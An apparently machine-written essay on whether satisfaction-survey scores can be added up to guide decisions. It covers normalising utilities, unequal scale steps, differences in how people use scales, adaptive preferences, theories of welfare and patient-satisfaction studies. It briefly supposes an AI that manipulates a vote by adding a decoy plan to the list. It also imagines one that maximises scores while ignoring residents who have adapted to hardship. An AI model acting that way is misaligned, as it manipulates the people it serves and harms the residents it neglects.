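A wins under all three methods, because each treats C's supporters as if they had only used a wider range of scores. That is a mistake if they really do care five times as much. With only two options, as in the choice between a swimming pool and a car park, the methods make the gap between a person's two scores the same for everyone. They then amount to a majority vote and choose the car park, although the pool's supporters care far more.

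The case for normalising is that raw scores reward exaggeration. If A's supporters changed their scores to 10, 5 and 0, A would win with 642 points. If B's supporters then did the same, the totals would be 510 for A, 505 for B and 485 for C, which is the same order as the Borda result. If a survey decides the budget, the AI could therefore learn no more from the scores than from a ranking. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) notes that normalising stops people from overshadowing others by reporting extremely high utilities. However, normalising also removes real differences in how strongly people feel overall.

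People can still gain by misreporting their scores for the plans in the middle. With equal ranges, six of B's supporters could score C as highly as B. C would then rise to 51.5 points and beat A, which those six like least. With equal variance, seven of them would have to do this.

Equal ranges and equal variance differ more when there are many options. Suppose that, out of ten plans, Ann loves one and is indifferent between the other nine, while Bob likes five equally and dislikes the other five equally. With equal ranges, Ann and Bob each score the plans they prefer 1 point above the rest. With equal variance, Ann's gap is 3.3 points and Bob's is 2, because nine of Ann's ten scores are the same. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues that equal variance is the most plausible way to give everyone an equal say.

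But equal variance gives Bob a reason to lie. If only two plans have a realistic chance of winning, one he likes and one he dislikes, he can score the other eight exactly halfway between them. The gap between his scores for the two plans then rises from 2 points to 4.5. With equal ranges it would stay at 1. Under one person, one vote, he has no scores to exaggerate, although he can still vote strategically. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, every normalisation that respects unanimity and avoids a dictator sometimes gives people a reason to lie.

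No such method is independent of irrelevant alternatives, either. Suppose the AI adds a terrible plan, D, which every resident scores at 0. With equal ranges, A's and B's supporters now score A, B and C close together, because all three are far better than D. C's supporters already scored B at 0, so their scores do not change. The new totals are 73 for A, 62 for B and 83 for C, so adding D changes the winner from A to C. Equal variance gives the same reversal. D reveals something about how A's and B's supporters see the other plans, but an AI that writes the list could add D to change the winner.

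### When a rough comparison is enough

The AI may not need to know exactly how one person's satisfaction compares with another's. Sen gives the example of the burning of Rome. We can be confident that Nero gained less from the fire than all the other Romans together lost, even if we can't measure anyone's feelings.

In the budget example, suppose a step between neighbouring plans is worth *k* points to C's supporters and 1 point to everyone else. The totals are then 502 for A, 533 − 32*k* for B and 465 + 32*k* for C. B wins if *k* is below about 0.97, and C wins if it is above about 1.16. A wins only between those values, when C's supporters care about as much as everyone else. An AI with good evidence that C's supporters care at least a fifth more than the others could choose C without knowing how much more.

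Roberts describes two ways for the AI to proceed if it cannot tell whether *k* is 1 or 5. One is to rank a plan above another only when it has the higher total for every possible value of *k*, which leaves A and C unranked. The other is to rank the plans by their expected totals, though Roberts admits that this involves some conjecture.

Expected totals also depend on whose points the AI treats as the fixed unit. If it fixes the points of A's and B's supporters, C has the higher expected total when the chance that *k* is 5 exceeds about 4 per cent. If it fixes the points of C's supporters instead, and rescales everyone else's, the chance has to exceed about 17 per cent. With a chance of 10 per cent, the town gets C in the first case and A in the second.

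### Adding is a moral choice

Suppose the AI has solved these problems, and a point means the same amount of welfare for everyone. One plan gives each of 100 residents 2 points. Another gives half of them 3 points each and the other half 1. Both plans total 200 points, so a rule that adds welfare ranks them equally. Sen objects to such a rule because it doesn't account for how welfare is distributed.

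The equal plan ranks higher under some other rules. One is to put the worst-off first, since they get 2 points under the equal plan and 1 under the other. Another is *Nash welfare*, named after the mathematician John Nash, which multiplies people's points instead of adding them. Each pair of residents then scores 2 × 2 = 4 under the equal plan and 3 × 1 = 3 under the other. A prioritarian who added the square roots of people's points would also choose the equal plan, by 2.83 to 2.73 for each pair.

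The sum would favour the unequal plan if the luckier half got more than 3 points. Nash welfare would favour it only if they got more than 4, and the worst-off rule never would.

An advantage of Nash welfare is that multiplying all of one person's scores by ten doesn't change how the plans rank, because it multiplies every plan's result by ten. But Nash welfare needs a meaningful zero. If everyone had 10 more points under both plans, the comparison for each pair would be 144 to 143 instead of 4 to 3. A score of 0 also makes the product 0, so one resident could veto a plan by giving it a 0.

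Some attitudes to inequality need still more information. Suppose a rule for two people uses comparisons of both gaps and levels, and treats welfare of 10 each as exactly as good as 8 and 14. Roberts shows that it must also treat 10 each as exactly as good as 9 and 12, and as 6 and 18. The rule cannot become more averse to inequality as the inequality grows. The AI would need a fixed standard from outside the comparisons for that, such as a level of welfare that counts as poverty.

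Choosing a unit and choosing a moral rule can be the same choice. For preferences between lotteries, Caradonna and Raines show that Harsanyi's sum, the sum with equal ranges and Nash welfare are all sums of comparable utilities, each in a different unit. They conclude that when preferences allow more than one common unit, choosing between those units requires further economic or moral considerations.

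## What the number on a satisfaction survey measures

An AI that adds up satisfaction scores treats every point as the same amount of satisfaction. This is right only if going from 3 to 4 is as big an improvement as going from 7 to 8, different people use the scale in the same way, and each person uses it in the same way from one survey to the next.

### Equal steps

Suppose a town asks people in two districts how happy they are:

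| Answer | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 30% | 15% |
| Pretty happy | 20% | 45% |
| Not happy | 50% | 40% |

If the AI scores the answers 2, 1 and 0, the north leads 0.80 to 0.75. But the answers show only the order of the levels of happiness, not the distance between them. If the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy" is a fifth as big as the step below it, the scores should be 1.2, 1 and 0, and the south leads 0.63 to 0.56. The south leads whenever the top step is less than two-thirds the size of the bottom one.

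This can happen because the north has more people at both extremes. If it had a larger share of "very happy" people and also a larger share who were at least "pretty happy", it would rank higher under any scoring that gave happier answers higher numbers.

*The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2014) argues that even such a lead proves little. Each answer covers a range of happiness, and people say "very happy" once their happiness passes some threshold. Researchers often assume that happiness follows a bell curve and fit one to the answers. If the threshold for "pretty happy" is 0 and the threshold for "very happy" is 1, the north's curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.91, and the south's has a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.78. By these curves, the south is happier on average.

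But the answers fit other curves equally well. If *u* is a person's happiness on the original scale, we could use e^*u* instead, which keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the top of the scale. The averages are then about 6.2 for the north and 1.6 for the south.

Bond and Lang prove that a reversal of this kind is almost always possible. They assume that happiness has no upper or lower limit and that both groups' curves have the same basic shape. The curves then cross unless they have exactly the same spread, because the group with the wider spread has more people at both extremes. Stretching the top of the scale raises that group's average more than the other's, and stretching the bottom lowers it more. Enough stretching at one end will therefore reverse any ranking of the averages without changing anyone's answers.

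"The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales" shows that several well-known findings depend on whether researchers assume that happiness follows a bell curve or a stretched version of one. These include the findings that an American programme that helped families leave poor neighbourhoods made them happier, and that women's happiness has declined relative to men's.

One remedy is to tie the happiness scale to something measurable, such as the risk of suicide. Bond and Lang reply that different outcomes could give different rankings, and that researchers might as well study the outcome itself. They accept, for example, that the housing programme reduced symptoms of depression.

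Another remedy is to compare medians, because stretching the scale does not change which person is in the middle. In the example, the south's median resident is "pretty happy", while the north's is on the border between "not happy" and "pretty happy". But an AI that maximised the median could make the least happy 40 per cent of residents miserable without lowering the median.

### How uneven the steps are

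Bond and Lang's proof allows any amount of stretching. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, ask how much it takes to overturn a result and how much is realistic. They measure how far a scale departs from equal steps by

C = (standard deviation of the step sizes) / (largest possible standard deviation).

C is 0 if all the steps are equal and 1 if a single step covers the whole scale. In the two-district example, the ranking changes at C = 0.2, when the bottom step takes up 60 per cent of the scale and the top step 40 per cent. The scores of 1.2, 1 and 0 are much more extreme, with C = 0.67.

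To find realistic values of C, the researchers surveyed 1,127 adults in Britain and the United States. People rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, then moved sliders to show how far apart they had taken the numbers to be. The sliders started in random positions so the display would not suggest an answer. Among the 883 people who passed attention and comprehension checks, the average value of C was 0.174, after adjustments that included one for people who had not moved the sliders as far as they meant to. About 36 per cent said they had wanted the steps to be equal, and few had values above 0.5.

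Other methods gave averages between about 0.12 and 0.24. One compared people's ratings of their own height or weight on a 0–10 scale with their actual height or weight. It depends on people rating their satisfaction the same way they rate their height. The slider test depends on people knowing how they turn a feeling into a number. The methods broadly agree, which is reassuring, although none measures satisfaction directly.

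Kaiser and Lepinteur then recalculated 28,522 estimates, from 73 economics papers, of how reported wellbeing varies with factors such as income or marriage. If any stretching is allowed, about 60 per cent of the estimates can change sign, so something that seemed to raise wellbeing would seem to lower it. If C can be no higher than about 0.2, the share falls to 25 per cent. In an earlier version of the paper (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025), they put the share at about 20 per cent because they treated only values of C up to 0.15 as plausible.

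These percentages make the findings look more fragile than they are. About 81 per cent of the estimates were for background factors and were not printed in the papers. Realistic stretching reversed almost none of the statistically significant estimates that the papers discussed. An AI could therefore be fairly confident that unemployment goes with lower satisfaction and higher income with higher satisfaction.

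The problem also affects questions about trust and attitudes to risk. In five leading economics journals, 41 per cent of estimates about wellbeing could change sign under some stretching of the response scale, compared with 58 per cent for trust and 56 per cent for attitudes to risk.

### Trade-offs

Estimates of how much one thing matters compared with another are much less secure. Kaiser and Lepinteur divided the effect of unemployment by the effect of a rise in income of about 172 per cent, which is one unit on the natural logarithm scale. The average ratio across studies, ignoring its minus sign, could be from 2 to 5 under realistic stretching and from 1 to 10 under any stretching.

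They also worked through an example using 1.2 million American survey responses. If the steps are equal, someone on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 more a year to make up for being unemployed. With C at 0.2, the figure could range from $186,000 to $312,000.

An AI that divides a budget needs these ratios, because it can't choose between two good uses of money just by knowing that both are good. Suppose the same money could either save one person's job or raise 30 people's incomes by 10 per cent. The raises would add about 2.9 to the sum of their log incomes. If the ratio is 2, the raises do more for satisfaction, and if it is 5, saving the job does.

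A council unsure of the ratio might split its money between jobs and incomes. An AI that maximised the score would tend to put all of it into whichever seemed better, even if that option came out ahead only because of how someone had numbered the survey answers.

Such an AI would also spend money where a point costs least. Suppose it costs £60 to raise someone from 7 to 8 and £100 to raise someone from 2 to 3. The AI would spend its whole budget on people at 7. But if the step from 7 to 8 is only half as big as the step from 2 to 3, the same gain in satisfaction costs £120 for people at 7, and the money would do more good for people at 2.

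The economist Miles Kimball suggests treating the size of the steps as partly an ethical question. The *Workshop Summary* (2026) from The Unjournal, which publishes reviews of research, reports his argument that if people understand the scale, we can ask them how much they care about inequality on it. They might say, for instance, that a rise from 2 to 3 should count twice as much as a rise from 7 to 8. The AI could use those weights without knowing how big the steps really are. But the residents would then be deciding how much priority to give less satisfied people, and they may disagree about that as much as they do about the budget.

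### The same scale for different people

Even if the steps on each person's scale are equal, one person's steps can be bigger than another's. In the budget example, C's supporters may score the plans 10, 5 and 0 because they care more than other residents or because they use more of the scale.

In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) try to measure how differently people use rating scales by asking *calibration questions*, which should have the same answer for everyone. In some, people rate something they can see, such as how dark a circle is, from 0 to 100. In others, called *vignettes*, they read a short description of a person's life and rate it as they would their own. If two people see the same circle and give it different numbers, they are probably using the scale differently.

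Suppose Ann rates three circles 20, 50 and 80, while Bob rates them 35, 50 and 65. Bob's ratings fit the formula

Bob's rating = 25 + 0.5 × Ann's rating.

If Bob then rates his life at 60, that corresponds to 70 on Ann's scale. Benjamin and colleagues use two numbers to describe how each person's use of the scale differs from the average respondent's. A *shifter* moves all of a person's answers up or down, and a *stretcher* spreads them out or squeezes them together.

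They tested the model on 3,358 people recruited through MTurk, an online marketplace for small tasks. People who gave higher numbers on the calibration questions also tended to report higher wellbeing, and people who used more of the scale on the calibration questions used more of it on the wellbeing questions. About three-fifths of the variation in scale use was common to different kinds of question. Ratings of circles can therefore partly correct ratings of life satisfaction.

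Correcting for general differences in how people use the scale hardly changed how life satisfaction varied with characteristics such as age and income, but it changed several of the results for anxiety. People's use of the scale differed less around the average answer for life satisfaction than around the average for anxiety.

When the researchers corrected for differences in how people use the scale and for random error, the estimated inequality in wellbeing, measured as variance, fell by more than half. Without this correction, an AI that tried to help the least satisfied people would often pick people who just tend to choose low numbers. But with only a few calibration questions, the corrected score for any one person is biased and noisy, so the researchers correct averages and relationships across many people. An AI could use their method to compare average satisfaction in two districts,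 but not to find the least satisfied person in a district.

To check their correction, Benjamin and colleagues asked people to rate their own height from 0 to 100. The corrected ratings matched actual heights better than the raw ratings did. This is good evidence that the method removes some differences in how people use scales, but it cannot show that the method removes all the differences that affect life satisfaction ratings.

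Economists Caspar Kaiser and Alberto Prati reviewed the paper. Both praised it highly, but Kaiser pointed out a conflict between two of its assumptions, according to The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025). The method assumes that people perceive each calibration question the same way and that they use the scale for it as they do for their own wellbeing. People probably agree on how dark a circle is, but they may not rate darkness the way they rate their lives. A vignette is closer to the question about their own wellbeing, but they may imagine different details or sympathize with the character to different degrees.

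Prati's main concern was that a large survey might have room for only two or three calibration questions. It is unclear how well the correction works with so few. In comments on the paper, Kaiser (2026) also asks whether the results hold outside the United States and in traditional surveys.

Kaiser was encouraged that the correction had little effect on the results for life satisfaction. At the workshop in March 2026, Kimball and his coauthor Ori Heffetz described more recent, less encouraging results from a nationally representative panel of about 10,000 Americans. Correcting for scale use did not change whether income and unemployment seemed good or bad, but the estimate of how much money would make up for unemployment could change by a factor of five. Differences in how people use the scale therefore cause the same problem as unequal steps, which is that an AI can learn what helps but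 not how much.

Comparisons between countries are harder still. *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales* (Plant, 2020) reviews conflicting evidence. In one European survey, 64 per cent of Danes said they were "very satisfied" with their lives, compared with 16 per cent of French people. This difference disappeared when researchers used vignettes to correct for differences in how people used the scale. But a study of migrants to Canada from more than 100 countries found that their life satisfaction came to resemble that of other Canadians, wherever they had come from. This suggests that people in different countries use similar scales, provided that the migrants did not change theirs when they moved.

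Plant thinks the vignettes are more likely to be flawed, because people disagree about how satisfied the character in a vignette would be. That is a fair criticism, but migrants may learn to talk about their lives the way people around them do, so neither method settles the question.

### The same person over time

Plant gives the example of Sam, a professional tennis player who rates his happiness at 8 out of 10. Sam then has an accident and can no longer play, but a year later he again answers 8. He may have *adapted* and be as happy as before. Or he may have *recalibrated* his scale, and be less happy but need less happiness to call it an 8. Both may have happened to some extent.

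The same uncertainty would arise if the AI closed the town's library and satisfaction fell, then recovered within a year. If residents had adapted, their satisfaction would really have recovered. If they had recalibrated, the loss would still be there but would no longer show up in the scores. (Whether it is acceptable to rely on people adapting to bad conditions is a separate moral question.)

The main evidence for adaptation is that in surveys that follow the same people for years, reported satisfaction usually recovers after a bereavement, but much less after someone becomes unemployed or disabled. Plant argues that if people recalibrated after every major event, their scores would recover from all of them. He also sees an evolutionary reason for the pattern, since endless grief has little use but continuing pain can warn of a continuing problem. The uneven recovery makes it unlikely that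 recalibration explains everything, though people could still recalibrate more after some events than others.

Researchers can also use people's memories to test whether they keep the same scale over time. Prati and Claudia Senik (2020) showed people in a long-running German survey nine simple graphs and asked which best matched how their life satisfaction had changed. On average, the past answers of the people who chose each graph followed its shape. Plant argues that if people had changed their scales, their memories would have to be wrong in just the right way to produce this match. The simpler explanation is that they kept roughly the same scale and remembered well.

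That argument works better for groups than for individuals. In one comparison, people's memories of how satisfied they had been a year earlier correlated at only 0.5 with what they had said at the time. Either faulty memory or a change in how people used the scale could explain the difference.

There is also direct evidence that people's use of the scale changes over time. When Benjamin and colleagues surveyed people again, typically about seven weeks later, nearly 90 per cent of the variation in how much of the scale people used ("stretchers") had persisted, but only about half of the variation in whether they leaned towards high or low numbers ("shifters"). Plant also cites evidence that people judge "perfect health" against others of their own age, so someone could give the same rating at 40 and at 80 although their health had become much worse.

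An AI could detect a general drift towards higher or lower numbers by repeating the same calibration questions every year. But if Sam's accident changed only what he counts as a good life, his ratings of circles would stay the same. The AI would have to ask him how he would now rate the year before the accident, and his answer would depend on his memory.

### Question order and mood

Answers can also depend on the order of the questions. Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Norbert Schwarz (1988) asked students how happy they were with life and how often they went on dates. The two answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but had a correlation of 0.66 when the dating question came first, apparently because the students were already thinking about dating. Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi (2005) reviewed many such studies and found that the effect of question order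 was usually small.

But some order effects are large. The economist Angus Deaton (2012) analysed surveys in which the polling company Gallup interviewed about 1,000 Americans a day, before and after the financial crisis of 2008. For a time, Gallup asked a random half of them questions about politics before asking them to rate their lives. That half rated their lives lower than the other half did, by more than ratings fell during the worst of the crisis. Because Gallup assigned these questions at random, the difference must have come from the questionnaire rather than from people's lives.

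Deaton's result would matter for an AI that compared scores from year to year. If someone added political questions to the town's survey, satisfaction could fall sharply even though nothing in the town had changed. A larger sample would not help, because the questions would affect everyone who answered them. Plant replies that such effects are harmless if every survey follows the same format. That is true when comparing people who answer the same questions, as long as the questions affect them equally. But keeping the format fixed does not show which question order gives the right level of satisfaction.

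The evidence that passing moods distort answers is weaker. Schwarz and Gerald Clore (1983) telephoned people on sunny and rainy days and found that those called on sunny days reported more satisfaction with life. The difference disappeared when the interviewer first asked about the weather, as if people then realised why they felt as they did. The study became a standard example of how unreliable satisfaction surveys are.

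Larger studies have not confirmed it. Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless (2013) compared the life satisfaction of more than a million Americans with the weather on the day they answered, and found either no relationship or a tiny one. Stevie Yap and colleagues (2017) tried nine times to change people's reported satisfaction by changing their mood, but the effects were generally small and inconsistent. Moods also vary from person to person, so their effects should mostly cancel out in a large survey. For an AI that uses surveys, the wording and order of the questions would be a bigger concern than the weather.

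### Plant's defence

The philosopher Plant argues that satisfaction scores are probably close to *cardinally comparable*, meaning that a one-point change reflects about the same change in feeling across people and over time. He reasons that people answering a survey want the reader to know how they feel, but can't agree with other respondents on what the numbers mean, so they have to guess how everyone else will use the scale.

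The economist Thomas Schelling studied such guesses by asking students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Station. An obvious choice like this is called a *focal point*. Plant suggests that the focal point for a 0–10 scale is equal steps, with 0 and 10 as the lowest and highest levels that people actually experience. Unequal steps would be a poor choice because there are endless ways to make them unequal, and nobody could guess which one someone else had in mind.

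For the scores to be fully comparable, four things must be true:

- Feelings themselves come in amounts, so that one can be stronger than another by more or by less.
- People report their feelings in equal steps.
- Each person's 0 and 10 mean the same from one time to another.
- Different people's 0 and 10 mean the same.

Plant thinks it is clear from experience that feelings differ in amount as well as rank, since being thrown into a bath of acid would be much worse than stubbing a toe, not just worse. If feelings could only be ranked, no survey could measure the gaps between them.

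As evidence that the steps on the scale are equal, he cites a study by Alan Krueger and David Schkade (2008), who asked people about their feelings on two occasions and found that the answers changed by about as much for happy people as for unhappy ones. If each point stood for a doubling of happiness, the real changes in happiness for someone at 8 would have to be 32 times as large as for someone at 3, which seems very unlikely. This is a good argument against the extreme stretching that Bond and Lang's proof allows, but not against the mild unevenness that Kaiser and Lepinteur found.

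The claim that people share the same end points is the weakest part of the defence. Plant notes that answers from around the world are spread across the whole scale. We would expect this if 0 and 10 stood for the real limits, but also if people used their own best and worst experiences as the limits, and he cites a small study in which American students compared themselves with their own past. One of the most common questions encourages this by asking people to imagine a ladder whose top is "the best possible life for you". Someone with few opportunities might put the top of that ladder much lower than someone with many.

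Plant's argument does not require everyone to use the scale in exactly the same way, because individual differences can cancel out in a large group. The differences cancel out only if they are unrelated to the groups that the AI compares, and Benjamin and colleagues found that scale use varies with demographic characteristics. But they also found that it varies much more within demographic groups than between them, which supports Plant's view that averages are more trustworthy than individual scores.

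In the budget example, even roughly comparable scores could show whether C's supporters care five times as much as everyone else, though perhaps not whether they care 20% more.

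## Whether reported satisfaction is welfare

Suppose researchers solved these measurement problems, so that a survey recorded exactly how satisfied each person was. There would then be a simple argument for building a machine to maximise the scores:

1. A person's answer shows how satisfied that person is.
2. Being satisfied is what makes a person's life go well.
3. So a machine that raises the scores makes people's lives go better.

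The first step is now true by assumption. The second is a claim about welfare, and most theories of welfare reject it.

### What makes a life go well

*Hedonism* holds that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Life satisfaction is a judgement, and it can differ from how someone's days feel. A medical student may be satisfied with her life even though she is tired and anxious most days.

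Donald Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Daniel Kahneman (2003) separated judgement from experience in a trial with 682 patients having a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible tube. For a random half of the patients, doctors left the tube's tip in place for a short time at the end. This prolonged the discomfort but made the last moments milder, and these patients later rated the whole procedure as about 10 per cent less unpleasant. A hedonist who adds up the discomfort of each moment would call the longer procedure worse, but an AI that maximised the ratings would choose it.

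Many philosophers reject hedonism because of a thought experiment by Robert Nozick (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, and thought we would refuse to plug in because we want to do things, not just feel as if we were doing them. But when Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine they were already in such a machine, 46 per cent chose to stay. People may therefore be reluctant to plug in partly because they are attached to the life they already know.

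*Desire theories* hold that a life goes well when what the person wants actually happens, whether or not they feel satisfied. The philosopher Shelly Kagan describes a businessman who dies content, believing that his family loved him and his colleagues respected him, when neither was true. He would have given a high score on a satisfaction survey, although he had little of what he wanted. Many desire theorists count only the desires that people would have if they knew the facts, which makes reported satisfaction an even less reliable measure of welfare.

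The second step of the argument fits best with *life-satisfaction theories*. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), L. W. Sumner defends a theory in which welfare depends on people's satisfaction with their own lives, provided that satisfaction is *authentic*. Authentic satisfaction is informed, meaning that learning the truth would not destroy it, and autonomous, meaning that it does not come from indoctrination or similar pressure. Sumner would accept people's reports unless there was reason to doubt one of these conditions. The businessman's satisfaction is not informed, but an AI that had only his score could not detect this.

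Daniel Haybron objects that satisfaction with life depends partly on what a person counts as good enough, which the facts of their life do not settle. A man with a painful illness may be satisfied because he thinks people should be grateful for what they have. If he thinks instead about what he once hoped to do, he may be dissatisfied. Neither attitude is a mistake, and his life goes no better on the days when he feels grateful. His satisfaction really changes, so he is not just using the survey scale differently. If people in one town prize gratitude and people in another prize ambition, this could create a lasting difference in reported satisfaction that a larger survey would not remove.

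*Objective-list theories* hold that some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Satisfaction may be one item on the list, but someone has to decide what the list includes. Critics such as Peter Railton object that something cannot be good for a person if it would not appeal to them at all even when they understood it fully.

Satisfaction can still be useful evidence of welfare under all four theories, since people who are in pain, lonely or unable to get what they want tend to be less satisfied. A council that saw satisfaction fall in one district would have good reason to find out why. The evidence is least reliable for people who are content despite lacking something important.

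### Contentment under hardship

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain *adaptive preferences*, which shift, without the person choosing the change, to match what that person can get. He distinguished them from preferences that people deliberately train in themselves, as a Stoic does, and from those they learn by trying the alternatives. The fox has done neither, and it would probably want the grapes again if it could reach them. A machine that maximised satisfaction would have no reason to give people more options if they had already become content without them.

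Amartya Sen argued that people who live with lasting deprivation often come to take pleasure in small mercies, because constant grief would make life unbearable. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he cites a health survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Among widowers, 48.5 per cent said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5 per cent of widows, whom Sen considered an especially deprived group. The survey asked about health rather than satisfaction, but people might play down their dissatisfaction in the same way.

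In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who spent decades carrying bricks at a kiln in southern India. Women earned less than men there and could not move up to better-paid work. Jayamma did not protest, because she saw this as the way things were.

In the budget example, suppose plan B would repair damp flats for 33 residents who stopped minding the damp long ago, raising their satisfaction by 0.2 points each. Plan C would build tennis courts, raising the satisfaction of 32 other residents by 0.5 points each. Total satisfaction would rise by 16 points under C and only 6.6 under B, so the AI chooses C. The AI has less reason to repair bad housing the more its residents have adapted to it.

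One objection is that this view disrespects poor people by treating them as unable to judge their own lives. Uma Narayan (2002) discusses women in a religious community in Delhi who live in seclusion and wear veils outside the home. Many of them dislike parts of this life but value the standing and security that come with it. Narayan argues that they are bargaining within limits they understand. Harriet Baber similarly argues that Jayamma may have made the best of poor options while still preferring better ones, as people do when they keep a bad job because they can't find another.

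Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 people with disabilities, and 54 per cent of those with serious and lasting disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. Outsiders often assume that such people have merely adapted to a bad situation. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who argues that disability is not in itself bad for people, replies that this reasoning is circular. Almost everyone's preferences adapt to their circumstances, and we call the change a distortion only if we already think the circumstances are bad. People once used the same reasoning to dismiss gay people who said they were happy.

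Barnes's argument implies that an AI could not correct for adaptation using satisfaction scores alone. It would need some other standard to distinguish the contented person in a damp flat from the contented wheelchair user.

But respect for people's reports does not support the satisfaction-maximising AI either. If people say they are content, that is a good reason not to force a change on them, though a much weaker reason to deny them something they might want. The town could offer to repair the flats and let each resident decide, without overriding anyone's judgement.

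People's choices can also reveal a loss that doesn't show up in their reported satisfaction. George Loewenstein and Peter Ubel (2008) discuss patients with colostomies, openings in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body. These patients report being about as happy as other people, but many would give up some of their remaining years to have normal bowel function again.

### Choosing something other than satisfaction

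Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, tested whether people choose what they expect to make them happiest or most satisfied. They surveyed 1,066 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, 1,000 adults from a representative national sample and 633 Cornell University students. One question offered a choice between a job that paid $80,000 a year and left time for 7.5 hours of sleep a night, and one that paid $140,000 but left time for only 6. Most respondents said both which job they would choose and which would give them a happier life. The researchers asked some people only one of these questions, to check whether asking one influenced the answer to the other.

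Across 13 such scenarios, the two answers matched 83 per cent of the time. Expected happiness or satisfaction predicted people's choices far better than any other single factor, which is good evidence that it matters a great deal to them.

When people's choices differed from what they thought would make them happier, they tended to differ in the same direction. Among the Denver patients, 12 per cent thought the job with more sleep would make them happier but chose the one with more pay, and only 1 per cent did the opposite. Among students who expected a difference in happiness, 35 per cent thought they would be happier following their passion but chose a more practical career, and 3 per cent did the opposite. When the researchers offered a choice between an apple and an orange, which should involve little besides enjoyment, only 5 per cent of the answers conflicted.

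Other expected effects helped explain the choices, especially those on people's sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status. Someone who takes the practical career to support a family may know that it will be less satisfying and still think it the better choice. But the choice could also be a mistake. The psychologist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues argue that people deciding between options give too much weight to things they can count, such as pay, and too little to how they will feel. If Hsee is right, an AI that picked the option people expected to be most satisfying would serve them better than their own choices do, but if people value purpose or family more than their own satisfaction, the AI would be overruling them. The survey can't show which is true, and its choices were hypothetical.

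In all seven scenarios that offered more money, people favoured the money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. Benjamin and colleagues point out that estimates based on satisfaction scores may therefore overstate what people would pay for something like a shorter commute.

It is also unclear whose life, and what part of it, a score describes. In *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2021) asked each of 3,040 Americans one of eight questions about their well-being, then asked what they had considered when answering. Even for a standard question about happiness, three-quarters had given some weight to other people, mostly their immediate family. If a mother's score partly reflects how her son is doing, an AI that adds her score to his counts his welfare twice.

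When answering the standard questions about happiness and satisfaction, people gave the most weight to the present but also considered the past and the future. This matters when an AI works out how much money would make up for unemployment, because the calculation gives a one-off payment if the scores describe only the current period and an annual payment if they describe a whole lifetime.

These results rely on people knowing how they reached an answer that typically took them about 13 seconds. Benjamin and colleagues found some support for the method, because the weights people gave to areas such as health and income correlated at 0.77 with estimates from an earlier survey about choices. Wording also mattered, as a question about "overall personal well-being" focused respondents more on their own present situation. Designers could therefore partly fix the problem by asking more precisely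 about what they want to know.

### Satisfied patients

Health insurers in the United States use patient satisfaction to help set doctors' pay, so medicine offers a test of what happens when satisfaction becomes a target. In *The Cost of Satisfaction*, Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012) used a national survey of 51,946 adults who had recently seen a doctor. Patients rated their care from 0 to 10 and said how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them. The researchers compared the most satisfied quarter of patients with the least satisfied, adjusting for age, income, insurance, health and earlier use of care.

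In the following year, the most satisfied patients cost 8.8 per cent more to treat and had 12 per cent higher odds of being admitted to hospital. Among the 36,428 patients with data on deaths, who were followed for an average of 3.9 years, the most satisfied had a 26 per cent higher risk of dying (confidence interval 5 to 53 per cent).

One possible explanation is that some doctors please patients by agreeing to tests and treatments that bring little benefit and some risk. Another is that seriously ill people depend more on their doctors and so rate them more highly. Fenton and colleagues doubted the second explanation because the satisfied patients reported better health, and the difference in mortality grew to 44 per cent when they left out patients with poor health and several chronic diseases.

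Critics still suspected that undetected illness explained the link. The health researcher Ron Hays also argued that the effect was implausibly large. *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality* analysed the same survey and found the link only for deaths that medical care could not have prevented. Of the five questions, only the one about time spent with the patient was significantly linked to mortality. Both results are consistent with doctors spending more time with people who are already dying.

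Several of the original researchers studied the question again in a larger sample of 92,952 people, of whom 907 died within two years (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019, *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample*). When they adjusted only for characteristics such as age and income, they found no link between satisfaction and mortality. When they also adjusted for how people rated their own health, the most satisfied quarter had 57 per cent higher odds of dying, but the link appeared only in women.

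This pattern could come from the way people answer surveys. Someone who tends to give high ratings may rate both their doctor and their own health too highly. After the adjustment, the researchers would be comparing that person with healthier people, and satisfaction would seem to be associated with more deaths.

*Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings* (Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues, 2021) avoided much of this problem by measuring treatment and satisfaction in different patients of the same doctors. It used insurance claims to estimate how often patients of 100,743 doctors and other primary care professionals received eight services of little value, such as brain scans for ordinary headaches. Patients whose doctors' practices involved more of this care did not give better ratings. The only notable difference was that they reported longer waits. This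 is evidence against the theory that unnecessary treatment makes patients more satisfied.

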